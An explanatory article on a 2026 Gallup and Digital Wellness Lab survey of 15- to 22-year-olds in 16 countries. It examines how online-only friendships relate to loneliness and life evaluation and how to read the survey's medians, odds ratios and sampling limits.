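# Online-only friendships and wellbeing in the 2026 Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab survey of young people

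## What did the survey ask, and of whom?

*Friendship in an Online-Offline World* is a report on the friendships, digital habits and wellbeing of people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. The American polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab, a research group at Boston Children's Hospital, published it on 17 November 2026, with funding from the Pinterest Impact Fund, a philanthropic fund of the image-sharing platform Pinterest. They found that young people with good close friendships in person tend to be less lonely and to rate their lives higher. They found no comparable link for friendships that exist only online, but this does not mean that such friendships do harm.

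Gallup has polled the public since the 1930s. The newer Digital Wellness Lab focuses on how interactive media affect the mental, social and emotional health of children and teenagers. It runs three to five "Pulse Surveys" a year, each taking weeks to go from questionnaire to published findings. The Lab concluded from one of these, a survey of 1,598 American adolescents, that digital spaces extend in-person connection rather than replace it. It therefore already had a view on the subject before the 2026 survey, which is much larger and extends well beyond the United States.

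### Who answered

The clearest press account of the survey's design is *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026), from FingerLakes1.com, a local news site in New York State. It reports that 15,925 people answered between 28 May and 21 August 2026. The researchers used nonprobability online samples in 14 countries, and probability-based samples with face-to-face interviews in the other two. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, slightly overstates the sample as "more than 16,000" and describes the method as online surveys, omitting the face-to-face interviews.

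The total averages about 995 people per country. Press accounts name eleven of the 16 countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, Japan, Australia and Brazil. All of these except Brazil are high-income countries, so "young people in 16 countries" should not be reported as "young people worldwide".

The survey covers about half the age range of Gen Z, usually defined as people born from 1997 to 2012, who were between 13 and 29 in the summer of 2026. It leaves out the youngest teenagers. It also leaves out people in their mid-twenties, many of whom have moved away for work and may rely on distant friends differently. The season could also matter a little, because in much of the northern hemisphere the fieldwork overlapped with the summer holidays, when pupils do not see their classmates every day.

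### Three kinds of friendship

Век's *Исследование* (2026), an article in a Russian online newspaper, sets out the three kinds of close friendship that the researchers distinguish. (Gault quotes them calling these "friendship modes".)

- An in-person friendship is one with somebody the young person meets face to face.
- A mixed friendship began in person and now runs mainly online. Old school friends who live in different cities and talk every evening by video are the obvious case.
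- An online-only friendship is one with somebody the young person knows only through the internet.

A respondent can have friends of all three kinds, and most young people combine online and face-to-face contact. It is therefore easy to confuse those who have an online-only friend (37% in the survey) with the much smaller group who have close friends online but no in-person friends (4%). Век, for example, attributes one set of ratings to people who have "only an online friend", but the ratings evidently come from everyone who has an online-only friend, most of whom also have in-person friends.

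The 4% group also differs slightly from what its label suggests. It includes people whose close friendships are all digital, and some of those friendships may be mixed. A student who has moved abroad and keeps up with everybody back home by phone could belong to it without ever having befriended a stranger online.

If two people meet in an online game and later start to see each other in person, their friendship is no longer online-only and presumably counts as in-person. Some of the best friendships that start online would then leave the online-only category, and those that remain would disproportionately be ones that distance, age or lack of interest kept from going further. A survey taken at a single moment cannot show how often this happens, but the possibility is a reason to read "online-only" as a description of where a friendship stands now, not how it began.

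### What the questions measured

For each kind of friend a respondent had, the researchers rated friendship quality as low, medium or high based on the respondent's own answers, without asking the friends. A high rating is described as a high level of support and closeness. Such ratings also depend on what a person expects from a friendship. Someone who wants only good company for an evening's gaming may be content with a friendship that another person would find unsatisfying.

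Life evaluation is a respondent's rating of their own life as a whole, which FingerLakes1.com says is on a 10-point scale. Gallup has long measured it with the Cantril ladder, named after the psychologist Hadley Cantril. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps from zero to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and say which step they stand on. They are judging their life overall rather than reporting their mood, so someone can choose step eight after a miserable, lonely week.

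Loneliness is the feeling of having less company, or poorer company, than one wants, and the exact wording of a question about it matters. Press accounts of the 2026 survey give the results but not the wording of the question. Gallup has asked about loneliness in at least two ways before. In a survey with Meta in 142 countries, it asked "How lonely do you feel?", and Nicioli's *The loneliness epidemic* reports that 24% of people aged 15 and over answered very or fairly lonely. Gallup has also asked about loneliness on the previous day. University of Virginia's *1 in 4 Young Men Are Lonely* cites Gallup data from 2023 and 2024 in which 25% of American men aged 15 to 35 had felt lonely "a lot" that day, against 18% of women of that age. The same article cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 16% of Americans said they felt lonely or isolated all or most of the time.

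These surveys covered different populations, so wording alone does not explain the gaps between their figures. Still, the same person could say yes when asked about loneliness yesterday and no when asked about loneliness most of the time. It is safer to compare groups within the 2026 survey, where everyone answered the same question, than to compare its results with the older percentages.

Besides friendship, the questionnaire covered household finances, safety at home, respondents' relationship with their main caregiver, and whether they had a trusted adult outside the family. Respondents also reported what they do online. Век's *Что влияет на благополучие молодёжи* (2026), an earlier article whose title means "What influences young people's wellbeing", lists short videos, long videos, shopping and selling, making and posting content, talking to people and looking things up. Other questions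 covered using AI for information, advice and company. A short screening questionnaire covered symptoms of anxiety and depression, but it does not provide a clinical diagnosis. The researchers combined three answers into a measure they call digital attachment: time spent on the platform a person uses most, going online in bed at night, and how often the person feels lost without a phone.

All this extra material has a use in the friendship analysis, because it lets the researchers compare people who are alike in other respects.

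### Reading the numbers

Many of the headline figures are medians across 16 countries. The researchers calculate a percentage for each country, order the percentages from lowest to highest, and take the point halfway between the eighth and ninth. As an invented example, suppose there were only five countries, where 20%, 30%, 37%, 45% and 80% of young people had a certain kind of friend. The median would be 37%, the middle figure. The ordinary average would be about 42%, because the one country at 80% raises it.

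A median of 37% therefore describes the typical country. It does not mean that 37% of the 15,925 respondents gave that answer, and small countries count as much as large ones. The press describes these figures loosely. Gault calls one of them a share of "the young people surveyed" and Век, in its later article, calls it an average across countries, while FingerLakes1.com calls it a median. The difference rarely matters much except when adding or subtracting the figures, because the medians for three groups that together include everyone need not add up to 100%.

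An adjusted association is a link that remains after the researchers take other measured differences between people into account. An invented example shows why they adjust. Suppose 40% of young people in struggling households are lonely, compared with 20% in comfortable ones, and having online-only friends makes no difference to loneliness in either group. Suppose also that three quarters of young people with online-only friends live in struggling households, compared with one quarter of those without. A simple comparison would find that 35% of those with online-only friends are lonely, compared with 25% of the rest. This ten-point gap comes entirely from household finances, so it disappears when young people are compared only with others in the same kind of household.

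Real analyses make this comparison for many characteristics at once, using a statistical model instead of a hand-made table. The finding on online-only friendships and life evaluation comes from such an analysis. FingerLakes1.com reports that having an online-only friendship was not associated with a comparable improvement once the researchers had accounted for the other types of friendship. Among people with similar in-person friendships, having an online-only friend predicts a much smaller advantage in life rating, if any, than having a good in-person friend does.

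Adjusted results are easy to over-read. The largest number in the coverage is a 3.4-point gap on the life scale between young people with comfortable finances, constant safety at home and a strong caregiver relationship, and those reporting the opposite. As Век points out, the two groups differ in all three ways, so nobody should expect improving just one to produce a gain that large. Adjustment also accounts only for what the researchers measured. If shy people feel lonelier and also make more of their friends online, but no question measured shyness, the model cannot remove its effect. This is one reason a single survey cannot show what causes what.

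The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 20% of a group are lonely, the odds of being lonely are 20 divided by 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. If a second group has twice the odds, its odds are 0.5, which means one lonely person for every two who are not. One in three of that group, or 33%, are therefore lonely, whereas doubling the percentage would give 40%.

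How far apart the two readings lie depends on the starting point:

| Share in the first group | Odds | Odds after doubling | Share in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 80% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 89% |

When something is rare, doubling its odds nearly doubles its share, but when it is common, the share rises by much less. A share of 80%, for example, can't double, because that would make it 160%. Statisticians like odds partly because they always convert to a possible percentage, however many times you multiply them.

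Век reports that young people in the survey who had a good in-person friendship had about twice the odds of being in the group doing best, compared with those without one. Russian uses the same word for odds and chances, so a reader of the article could easily think that twice as many of them were in that group. If half of those without such a friendship were in the group, doubled odds would mean that 67% of those with one were, which is a big difference but much less than double.

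### What a nonprobability sample can support

In a probability sample, researchers draw people at random from a list or map that covers the population, so everybody has a known chance of selection. This lets pollsters calculate a margin of error. A nonprobability online sample consists of people who joined a survey panel, clicked on an invitation or were recruited in some other way. Pollsters usually set quotas and weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. This can work well for those characteristics, but no census records how sociable people are or how many of their friends they have never met.

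Surveying people online is a weakness in a study of online friendship. People who fill in internet questionnaires tend to spend time online, so they may well have more online-only friends than other young people of the same age and sex in the same town. The shares in the 14 online countries may therefore be too high. The size of the sample does not correct this, because interviewing more people reduces only random error.

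Comparisons between groups are more reliable, since a panel with too many heavy internet users can still show whether lonely people differ from the rest. But who joins the panel can distort these comparisons too. Suppose loneliness and online-only friendships are unrelated in a population, with 1,000 people in each of the four possible combinations. If 100 people join from each combination, except that only 50 join from the group who are neither lonely nor have an online-only friend, then half of the panel members with an online-only friend are lonely, compared with two thirds of those without. Online-only friends would appear to protect against loneliness only because of who joined. A different pattern of joining could just as easily make them appear harmful. There is no particular sign that this happened in 2026, but a margin of error would not reveal it if it had.

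The two face-to-face countries raise a separate problem, because people may admit less loneliness to an interviewer than on a screen. If one of those countries looks less lonely than its neighbours, the reason could be the country or the method, and there is no way to tell which from the data. In a study of low youth wellbeing in countries including Argentina and Indonesia, the economist David Blanchflower found the same pattern since 2020 whether interviewers collected the data or people answered online. His finding concerns general wellbeing rather than friendship, but it counts against the idea that young people only appear unhappy because they are surveyed online. The problem should have little effect on the medians, because two countries out of 16 can shift the midpoint of the ranking by only a place or two.

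### The funder

Gallup is open about Pinterest's funding and includes the company's name in the title of its launch page, *Boston Children's Hospital – Pinterest Report Launch*. Meta had already commissioned similar research from Gallup, a 2022 survey of social connection in seven countries.

Pinterest, which funded the survey, had already worked with the Lab. In June 2023 they collaborated on the Inspired Internet Pledge, which the Lab created and Pinterest was the first to sign. Pinterest's *The Inspired Internet Pledge* (2023) lists the three principles that signatories accept: to learn which content and actions are associated with wellbeing and build products accordingly, to listen to people who have suffered harm online, and to share what they learn. Each signatory, including Pinterest, also writes down the specific steps it will take. The Lab manages and publishes these documents so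 that outsiders can hold the companies to account.

Pinterest also has something to gain from the results. On 1 September 2026, eleven weeks before the report came out, it released *The wellbeing edit* (2026), a document on its teenage users that calls "a reason to go offline" the best thing to find online and describes the platform as "for doing, not scrolling". Hutchinson (2026), in *Pinterest promotes its role in teen wellbeing*, places the document within a marketing campaign that had run through much of the year. The survey's results suit that campaign very well, because in-person friendships come out ahead and the only online activity that goes with lower life ratings is scrolling short videos, which TikTok and Instagram are known for. The finding that money, safety and parents matter more than online habits is also convenient for a technology company at a time when governments are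 restricting phones in schools.

None of this shows that anything is wrong with the numbers. The Digital Wellness Lab acknowledges that technology companies are among its donors. By its own account, it does no research for hire and does not endorse products. If a funder's interests do affect a survey like this one, they are much more likely to affect the choice of what to ask and what to put in the press release than to lead to invented answers. The best protection is to publish the questionnaire, as the Lab did for its study of belonging in the appendix to *Where Teens Find Belonging* (2025).

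The researchers also published at least one result that Pinterest's marketing department would not have wanted. In the report, as quoted by Gault, respondents who scroll when they feel lonely and those who spend time with people in person reported "nearly identical levels of perceived helpfulness" for the two remedies.

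## How many young people have online-only friends, and how many have no others?

In the typical country of the 16 surveyed, 93% of young people have a close in-person friend and 37% have a close online-only friend. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* notes that both figures are medians. Each is a share of people, so someone with one online-only friend counts the same as someone with a dozen. Both figures also include close friendships of any quality. Gault writes that around 93% have a "strong" in-person friendship, which is too generous because the figure includes people whose in-person friendship the researchers rated as low in quality.

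If a single country had exactly these figures, which add up to 130%, at least 30% of its young people would have both kinds of friend. At least four in five of those with an online-only friend would therefore also have an in-person friend.

### The 4% with no in-person friend

The actual overlap is larger. According to Век, only 4% of participants had close digital friendships but no friend they meet in person. Even if all of them have an online-only friend, 33% of young people have both kinds of friend, or about nine in ten of those with an online-only friend.

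The word "digital" almost certainly includes mixed friendships. Век uses it right after listing the three kinds of friendship, two of which are mainly or entirely online, but describes online-only friends as people known exclusively through the internet. The 4% is therefore the maximum share of young people whose close friends are all online-only. If half of the group have only mixed friendships, the share is 2%.

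The boundary is also a little blurred because respondents classify their own friendships. Two respondents might each have a best friend who moved to another city, whom they now see twice a year and message every day. One might call this an in-person friendship and the other a mixed one. If neither has any other close friends, only the second is counted in the 4%.

The researchers concluded, in Gault's paraphrase, that digital friendships complement in-person ones and do not replace them. The overlap is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because 93% of all young people have an in-person friend, so most members of nearly any group of them will too. If the two kinds of friendship were unrelated, 7% of the 37% with an online-only friend would lack an in-person one, or 2.6% of all young people. The real share is between zero and 4%, so it could be higher or lower than chance would produce.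 The figures do show that online-only friends have not replaced in-person friends for young people in general, but they don't show whether having an online-only friend makes a young person slightly more or less likely to have an in-person one.

### Young people with no close friend of any kind

Roughly 3% of young people have no close friends, either in person or digital, if we estimate from the other figures. A median of 93% have a close in-person friend, so a median of 7% do not. (The two medians add up to 100% because the country with the highest share of one group has the lowest share of the other.) Subtracting the 4% who have only digital friends leaves about 3%. Rounding alone could put the true figure anywhere from 2% to 4%, and it may include some people who skipped a question.

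That would be around 480 respondents. The researchers looked at what distinguishes people with none of the three kinds of friendship, and Gault quotes them as finding that "not having a trusted adult outside the family" stood out. The link remained substantial after they adjusted for country, gender, age, how urban the respondent's area is, and the relationship with parents or caregivers. A coach or youth worker may bring together young people who then become friends, for example, or a young person who finds it hard to trust anybody may end up with neither a trusted adult nor friends.

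Young people with neither online nor in-person friends do not belong in a comparison of the two kinds of friendship. But a loose phrase such as "young people without in-person friends" includes them along with the 4% whose only friends are online, and those with no friends at all may be considerably worse off.

### Online-only friends and only online friends

More than a third of young people in the survey have online-only friends, but the share who have no other friends is at most a ninth as large. It would therefore be wrong to say that more than a third "have only online friends".

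In a class of 30 that matched the medians, about eleven pupils would have an online-only friend. About one would have digital friends but no in-person friend, and about one more would have no close friend at all. A class talk about safety when making friends online would be aimed at the eleven. A teacher worried about isolation would be looking for the last two, and would learn very little about them by asking who has friends online.

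The same mix-up can distort how readers interpret findings other than headcounts. Век reports that 68% of young people with close online friends would like to spend more time with friends in real life. Most of them already have in-person friends, and many may simply want to see those friends more, as would plenty of people without any online friends. A reader who assumes they have no one to meet will misread the figure as a sign that they lack company.

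Results for everyone with an online-only friend can also hide how the few with no in-person friend are doing. Suppose, hypothetically, that 25% of those with both kinds of friend are lonely, compared with 60% of those with only online-only friends. Because the first group outnumbers the second by 33 to 4, about 29% of everyone with an online-only friend would be lonely. Loneliness is more than twice as common in the small group, yet including that group raises the overall figure by only four points. A modest result for the 37% with an online-only friend could therefore occur whether or not the 4% with no in-person friend are in serious trouble.

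### How precise the results for the small group can be

Four per cent of 15,925 is about 640 people, or an average of about 40 per country, though the actual count may differ somewhat if the 4% is a median like the headline figures. The sample is large enough to estimate the group's size. With simple random sampling, the margin of error on the 4% would be about 0.3 percentage points for the whole sample and just over one point in a single country.

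Describing the members of the group is much harder, because only their own answers count. Under simple random sampling, the usual 95% margin of error for a share *p* in a group of *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

If 30% of a group of 640 people were lonely, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so the true share would probably lie between 26% and 34%. For the 40 people in one country, the margin would be 14 points and the range would be 16% to 44%. The table gives the same calculation, also at 30%, for a larger and a smaller group.

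| Group | People in the whole sample | Margin | People per country | Margin in one country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has an online-only friend (37%) | 5,890 | 1 point | 370 | 5 points |
| Has digital friends but no in-person friend (4%) | 640 | 4 points | 40 | 14 points |
| Has online-only friends and no others, if 2% | 320 | 5 points | 20 | 20 points |

Comparing two countries is even harder because both estimates are uncertain. With 40 people in each, the margin of error on the difference would be about 20 percentage points. If the survey found that 22% of these young people were lonely in Spain and 38% in Poland, the gap could be due to chance.

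This calculation is only illustrative, and the real uncertainty is larger. The formula assumes that everybody in the population had the same chance of selection, which was not true in most of the countries. Weighting the answers usually widens the margins further. The formula also ignores careless answers, which can badly distort results for small groups. About 5,250 respondents have both an online-only and an in-person friend. If 2% of them mistakenly said they had no in-person friend, about 105 people would be wrongly counted in the group with online-only friends and no others, making up roughly a sixth of it. They would be fairly ordinary young people with friends nearby, so they would tend to make the group look less unusual than it is.

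Results for the 37% can therefore be compared between countries, with some care, but results for the 4% are useful only when all 16 countries are combined.

### American adults who met friends online

*Younger and LGBTQ Adults in the U.S. Stand Out for Finding Friendship* (McClain, 2026) reports that 24% of American adults, and 43% of those aged 18 to 29, first met at least one of their friends online. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, published these figures on the same day as the Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab report. Pew ran its survey from 26 May to 1 June 2026, and it normally draws respondents from a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses.

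Pew's 43% is close to Gallup's 37%, but the surveys differ in ways that affect the figures in different directions, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence. Pew asked how a friendship began, so its figure includes friends who have since met in person. It also covers friends in general, whereas Gallup's covers only close friends. Both differences should make Pew's share larger. The surveys' age ranges also overlap only from 18 to 22, and Pew's figure is for one country.

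Pew found that most of the Americans who had made friends online had since met them in person. Evidently, friendships that start online often stop being online-only. If the 24% is typical, fewer than 12% of American adults have friends from the internet and have met none of them. That figure leaves out people who have met some of their internet friends but not others, so it doesn't estimate how many adults have an online-only friend.

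Pew also found that the share who first met a friend online falls steeply with age, from 30% among people aged 30 to 49 to 16% among those aged 50 to 64 and 8% among those 65 and older. Older people made many of their friends before the internet was widespread, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean they are less willing to make friends online. It also doesn't show whether 15-year-olds in the Gallup survey differ from 22-year-olds, because Pew's youngest group starts at 18 and spans twelve years.

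Among LGBTQ adults, 45% first met a friend online, compared with 22% of other adults. This gap is about as wide as the one between the youngest adults and those in middle age. Age probably explains some of it, since LGBTQ adults in the United States are younger on average. It may also be partly because some LGBTQ adults can find few people like themselves nearby.

### American teenagers with friends they have never met

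The Digital Wellness Lab's own survey of belonging comes closer to the Gallup definition. The Lab surveyed 1,598 Americans aged 13 to 17 through an online research platform between 16 July and 8 August 2025. Half had friends they knew from online spaces and had never met in person. The summary has "friends" in quotation marks, but the questionnaire had a yes-or-no question about "close friends".

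Two surveys with similar definitions produced 50% and 37%. Age may account for some of the gap, as the Lab's respondents were younger. The United States may also be above the median of the 16 countries in the later survey. The Lab did not define "close" for teenagers, and a 13-year-old may apply the word to every member of a gaming group.

Boys were more likely than girls to have these friends (57% versus 43%). The Digital Wellness Lab also reports that boys felt notably more belonging in gaming spaces. This may explain part of the difference, since multiplayer games regularly put strangers on the same team. These figures don't establish whether the same gap exists among 15- to 22-year-olds in Japan or Brazil.

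Two thirds of the teenagers (67%) agreed that their online friends are just as important to them as the friends they know in person, while only half had a close friend they had never met. The Digital Wellness Lab's questionnaire may explain the difference. This item belongs to a set about people the respondent *met* online so, like Pew's question, it covers friends whom the teenager has since met face to face. The set also offers no neutral answer, so a teenager with no strong view had to agree or disagree.

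The Lab's main finding was that teenagers who felt more connected to their friends and more accepted at school also felt more belonging online and were more socially active there. The Lab defines belonging as feeling that one has a meaningful place in the world. Teenagers with the least support offline consistently felt the least belonging online, which suggests that lonely teenagers don't typically find online the company they lack at school.

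This result is more convincing for school than for friends, because the school questions are clearly about life offline. The six statements that measure connection to friends, such as "I have friends I am close to and trust completely", do not mention meeting in person, and they come soon after the question about close friends from online spaces. A teenager with close online friends and none at school could agree with all six and be counted as well supported offline. Cheerful or agreeable respondents might also give high answers to everything.

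A pattern across 1,598 teenagers also can't show what happens to the few who have no in-person friends. If they made up 4% of this sample too, there would be about 64 of them. Even if all 64 had found a place online where they felt they belonged, the overall trend would still be in the opposite direction.

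## Are young people with online-only friends lonelier?

Young people who often talk online with strangers or online-only friends tend to be lonelier than those who often talk with in-person friends or family. Those with better in-person friendships also tend to be less lonely, but the researchers found no comparable pattern for online-only friendships. In the typical country, 37% of young people have an online-only friend, but press accounts do not compare this group's loneliness with everyone else's.

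The size of these links is also unavailable. No press account gives an odds ratio for loneliness (the odds of being lonely in one group divided by the odds in another), a confidence interval (the range in which the true value probably lies), or the share of young people with each kind of friend who are lonely. The quotations in the press are consistent with young people who often talk with online-only friends being slightly lonelier than the comparison group or several times as likely to be lonely.

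Век reports two other figures that readers could mistake for the missing one. The doubled odds concern good in-person friendships and doing well in general, not online-only friends or loneliness. The other figure is that 42% of young people with very high digital attachment described marked loneliness, compared with 20% of those with low attachment (an odds ratio of about 2.9). But digital attachment describes phone habits, such as going online in bed, and not friendships, so a respondent could score very high by watching videos alone every night.

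Online-only friendship and digital attachment overlap a little. These friendships happen entirely on devices, and if a friend lives many time zones away, much of the contact may happen in bed at night. Young people who talk often with online-only friends may therefore score higher on digital attachment, and the links that friendship and attachment each have with loneliness may partly be the same link. Comparing these young people with equally heavy phone users who have no online-only friends would help separate the two.

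### Loneliness and the quality of each kind of friendship

| Kind of friendship | How loneliness varies with its quality |
|---|---|
| In-person | Falls as quality rises |
| Mixed | No result in press accounts |
| Online-only | "No comparable difference" between levels of quality |

In the last row, Gault is quoting the researchers. His paraphrase, that online friendships have "the same effect on loneliness" however people rated them, overstates their finding. "Comparable" allows for a small difference, and Век, describing loneliness and life evaluation together, calls the pattern for online-only friends much weaker rather than absent. "Effect" implies that the friendships cause or relieve loneliness, which a single survey can't establish. "Online friendships" would also normally include mixed ones, which the researchers' sentence doesn't cover.

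A result for mixed friendships would be useful because these friendships began in person, but people now keep them up much as they do online-only ones. If young people with better mixed friendships were less lonely, talking through a screen would be unlikely to explain why online-only friendships show no such pattern.

The smaller number of people with online-only friends probably doesn't explain the contrast with in-person friendships if the researchers combined all 16 countries. About 5,890 respondents have an online-only friend, so an even split between low, medium and high friendship quality would put nearly 2,000 in each group. If 30% of them were lonely, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 3 percentage points under simple random sampling, compared with about 2 points for in-person friendships. A ten-point difference would be clear in either case.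 In a single country, each online-only group would have only about 120 people and the margin would be 11 points, so the same difference could go undetected.

The in-person result is not surprising in itself. The researchers rate a friendship highly when it offers support and closeness, and loneliness is partly a lack of those things. Mood may also affect both answers, since someone who feels low may call themselves lonely and give their friends poor marks in the same sitting. But this applies to online-only friendships too. If unhappy respondents simply marked everything down, loneliness would fall as the quality of online-only friendships rose. It barely does, if at all, which suggests that the in-person result is about more than how people fill in questionnaires. (Lonely people might still be more generous about an online-only friend who is their main comfort, and this would flatten the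 pattern.)

About nine in ten young people with an online-only friend also have in-person friends, so the online-only result mainly describes that group. They may already have most of the company they want, so a good online-only friendship may make little difference to how lonely they feel. It may matter much more to the few with no in-person friend.

In an invented example, 25% of young people with both online-only and in-person friends are lonely, whether their online-only friendship is good or poor. Among those with no in-person friend, 70% are lonely if their online-only friendship is poor and 40% if it is good. There are 33 people with both kinds of friend for every four with no in-person friend, and good online-only friendships are equally common in both groups. Overall, about 30% of people with a poor online-only friendship would be lonely, compared with 27% of those with a good one.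 The 30-point difference among people with no in-person friend would shrink to three points in the combined group, which is about the smallest difference the survey could reliably detect.

The researchers concluded that no form of connection is "inherently better or worse" and that the quality of relationships matters greatly, according to *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026), a repost of Gault's article on the technology forum Slashdot. On loneliness, the published results support the point about quality only for in-person friendships.

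### Talking often with strangers or online-only friends

In a sentence that Gault quotes, the researchers also report more loneliness among respondents who often talk online with strangers or online-only friends than among those who often talk with in-person friends or family.

A stranger may be someone who was on a respondent's team in a game for twenty minutes, while an online-only friend may have listened to the respondent's troubles for years. If respondents who often talk with strangers tend to feel very lonely and those who often talk with online-only friends tend to feel little loneliness, a result that combines the two would hide the difference.

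The comparison group matters as well. The researchers did not compare people who often talk with online-only friends with people who rarely do. They compared them with people who often talk with in-person friends or family, and plenty of young people do both. In an invented group of 1,000, the numbers might look like this:

| Whom they often talk with | People | Lonely |
|---|---|---|
| Only strangers or online-only friends | 100 | 50 (50%) |
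| Both these and in-person friends or family | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Only in-person friends or family | 600 | 120 (20%) |

Of the 400 people who often talk with strangers or online-only friends, 110 are lonely, or about 28%. Of the 900 who often talk with in-person friends or family, 180 are lonely, or 20%. This matches the researchers' finding that loneliness is more common in the first group. But among people who often talk with in-person friends or family, those who also often talk with online-only friends are just as likely to be lonely as those who don't. The whole gap comes from the 100 people who seldom talk with anyone they know in person.

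The real figures may be very different from these hypothetical ones. But the published sentence would be true of the hypothetical figures too, so it does not show that talking with online-only friends is associated with loneliness after accounting for the other company young people have.

The press coverage also gives no sign that the researchers adjusted this comparison for other differences between people. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* reports an adjusted result on online-only friendships, but for life evaluation, not loneliness. For family, one such difference is almost unavoidable, because young people who get on badly with their parents are unlikely to talk with them often. That bad relationship alone may make them lonelier, whoever they talk with online.

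### Having an online-only friend and having nobody nearby

A headline about "young people with online friends" could refer to people in different situations, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally lonely. A girl who sees her classmates every day and writes once a month to somebody she met on a language forum has an online-only friend. A student abroad whose only close friends are old school friends she calls every night has mixed friendships, but no in-person or online-only friends. A boy who plays with the same online team every evening after football practice has in-person friends as well as online-only friends he talks with often.

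The result on frequent contact is relevant to the boy, although he may also belong to the comparison group. It is barely relevant to the girl, who rarely talks with her online-only friend. Press accounts don't report a loneliness result for people who, like the student, have no in-person friends.

Young people with poor in-person friendships are lonelier than those with good ones, but everyone in that comparison has an in-person friend. We can't conclude from this that young people who have only online friends are the loneliest of all. A student with several excellent friends in another country may be less lonely than someone whose only friend is a classmate they don't much like.

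A study of adults raises a similar problem. According to *Online friends you've never met may actually be making you lonelier* (2026), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, adults reported greater loneliness if a higher percentage of their connections were people they had never met face to face. That percentage can rise without anyone making a new friend online. If someone has eight friends nearby and two online-only friends, 20% of their friends are online-only. If six of the nearby friends move away and lose touch, the figure rises to 50%. If that person becomes lonelier, the obvious explanation is the loss of six friends.

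The adult finding agrees with the 2026 survey's result on frequent contact and suggests that the pattern isn't limited to young people. It doesn't justify the article's headline, since the same figures could appear if people with online-only friends were lonely because they had too few other friends.

### Welsh pupils and their online contacts

A much larger study from Wales offers some independent support, though it measured wellbeing, not loneliness. Cardiff University's *Adolescent wellbeing improved by online contact with close friends* (2022) describes research led by Rebecca Anthony, which used data on more than 38,000 pupils aged 11 to 16 from a nationally representative 2019 survey. Pupils who often communicated online with best friends and existing groups of friends had higher wellbeing. Friendships made only online were associated with lower wellbeing and poorer mental health.

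The pupils were younger than Gallup's respondents but belong to much the same generation, since those aged 11 to 16 in 2019 were roughly 18 to 23 in 2026. The Welsh researchers collected their data before the pandemic, so lockdowns cannot have caused the pattern.

All the contact in this comparison took place online, but the results were opposite depending on whom the pupils were talking with, so it is hard to attribute them to screen use alone. The comparison doesn't fully fill the gap on mixed friendships, though. A 13-year-old who messages her best friend in the evening has probably sat next to her at school that day, so theirs is an in-person friendship with some messaging added.

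Cardiff University's announcement gives no effect sizes, and in a sample this large even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that a link exists than that it is large. If the 38,000 pupils were split into two equal groups, with about 30% of each having low wellbeing, a gap of one percentage point would be statistically significant under simple random sampling. The real threshold would be somewhat higher because pupils at the same school tend to resemble one another.

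The category of friends also differs slightly, because "made only online" may, like Pew's question, include friends whom pupils later met. If those friendships tend to be better, as seems likely, the link with lower wellbeing could be stronger for friends whom pupils have never met.

The negative link was stronger in girls than in boys. Anthony's team suggests that girls' friendships tend to be more intimate and more fragile, and that friendships made online may lack that intimacy and add to the fragility. If loneliness follows the same pattern in the 2026 survey, a single figure for both sexes would understate the link for girls and overstate it for boys.

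The announcement's title misleadingly says that online contact "improved" wellbeing, which a survey taken once cannot show. Cheerful, popular pupils have more friends to message, which could explain the positive link. The researchers also asked about cyberbullying and online victimisation, which might account for part of the negative link if pupils who talk with people they have never met experience more of it.

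### Why lonely teenagers can be just as connected

A 2026 report by the Child Mind Institute, an American children's mental health charity, seems at first to contradict this. Lonely teenagers reported nearly the same level of digital connection as their less lonely peers, according to *Digitally Connected but Lonely* (2026) by The White Hatter, a Canadian organisation that teaches internet safety. If online contact went with loneliness, one might expect lonely teenagers to report more of it.

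But the same amount of contact can be with different kinds of friends. Two teenagers might each chat online for ten hours a week, one mostly with school friends and the other mostly with online-only friends. They would be equally connected by hours of contact, but the 2026 survey suggests that the second is more likely to be lonely.

"Digital connection" could also mean how connected teenagers feel online, rather than how much they talk. In that case, the finding fits the result on friendship quality fairly well. Lonely teenagers would feel about as connected online as others do yet still be lonely, just as young people with good online-only friendships seem to be about as lonely as those with poor ones. The differences between lonely young people and others would then lie mostly outside their online lives.

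This is harder to reconcile with the Digital Wellness Lab's 2025 survey, in which American teenagers with the least support offline also felt the least belonging online. Lonely teenagers presumably have less support offline, so they should feel less connected online too. The results may differ because the questions did. The Lab used "belonging" to mean having a meaningful place in the world, which is more than a group chat can easily provide. A teenager could feel connected to the others in the chat but doubt that anyone would notice if she left.

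The White Hatter also reports that 72% of teenagers said doing things together online helped them feel connected. The figure covers teenagers in general, who may well have been doing these things with classmates, so it isn't evidence that online-only friends relieve loneliness.

In the Child Mind Institute's report, however, heavy passive scrolling was linked to greater loneliness. The Gallup and Digital Wellness Lab researchers found the same for frequent scrolling of short videos. Gault reports that six in ten of their respondents often or always scroll when they feel lonely, so the link could exist even if scrolling doesn't affect loneliness. If young people who often talk with strangers online also scroll more than those who often talk with family, part of the difference in loneliness between the two groups may have little to do with whom they talk to.

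## How do online-only friendships compare in quality and in life satisfaction?

Young people rate their in-person friendships more highly than their online-only ones. Good in-person friendships are also associated with higher life evaluations, while online-only friendships have no comparable association.

| | In-person | Mixed | Online-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people with a close friend of this kind | 93% | No figure in press accounts | 37% |
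| Share who rate the friendship high in quality | 41% | No figure in press accounts | 26% |
| Life evaluation | Higher if quality is medium or high | No result in press accounts | No comparable gain |

### How highly young people rate each kind of friendship

In Век, 59% of in-person friendships and 74% of online-only ones fall short of a high rating, which is more than one might expect for close friends. The gap of 15 percentage points is far too large to be due to chance, but many online-only friendships are still rated higher than many in-person ones.

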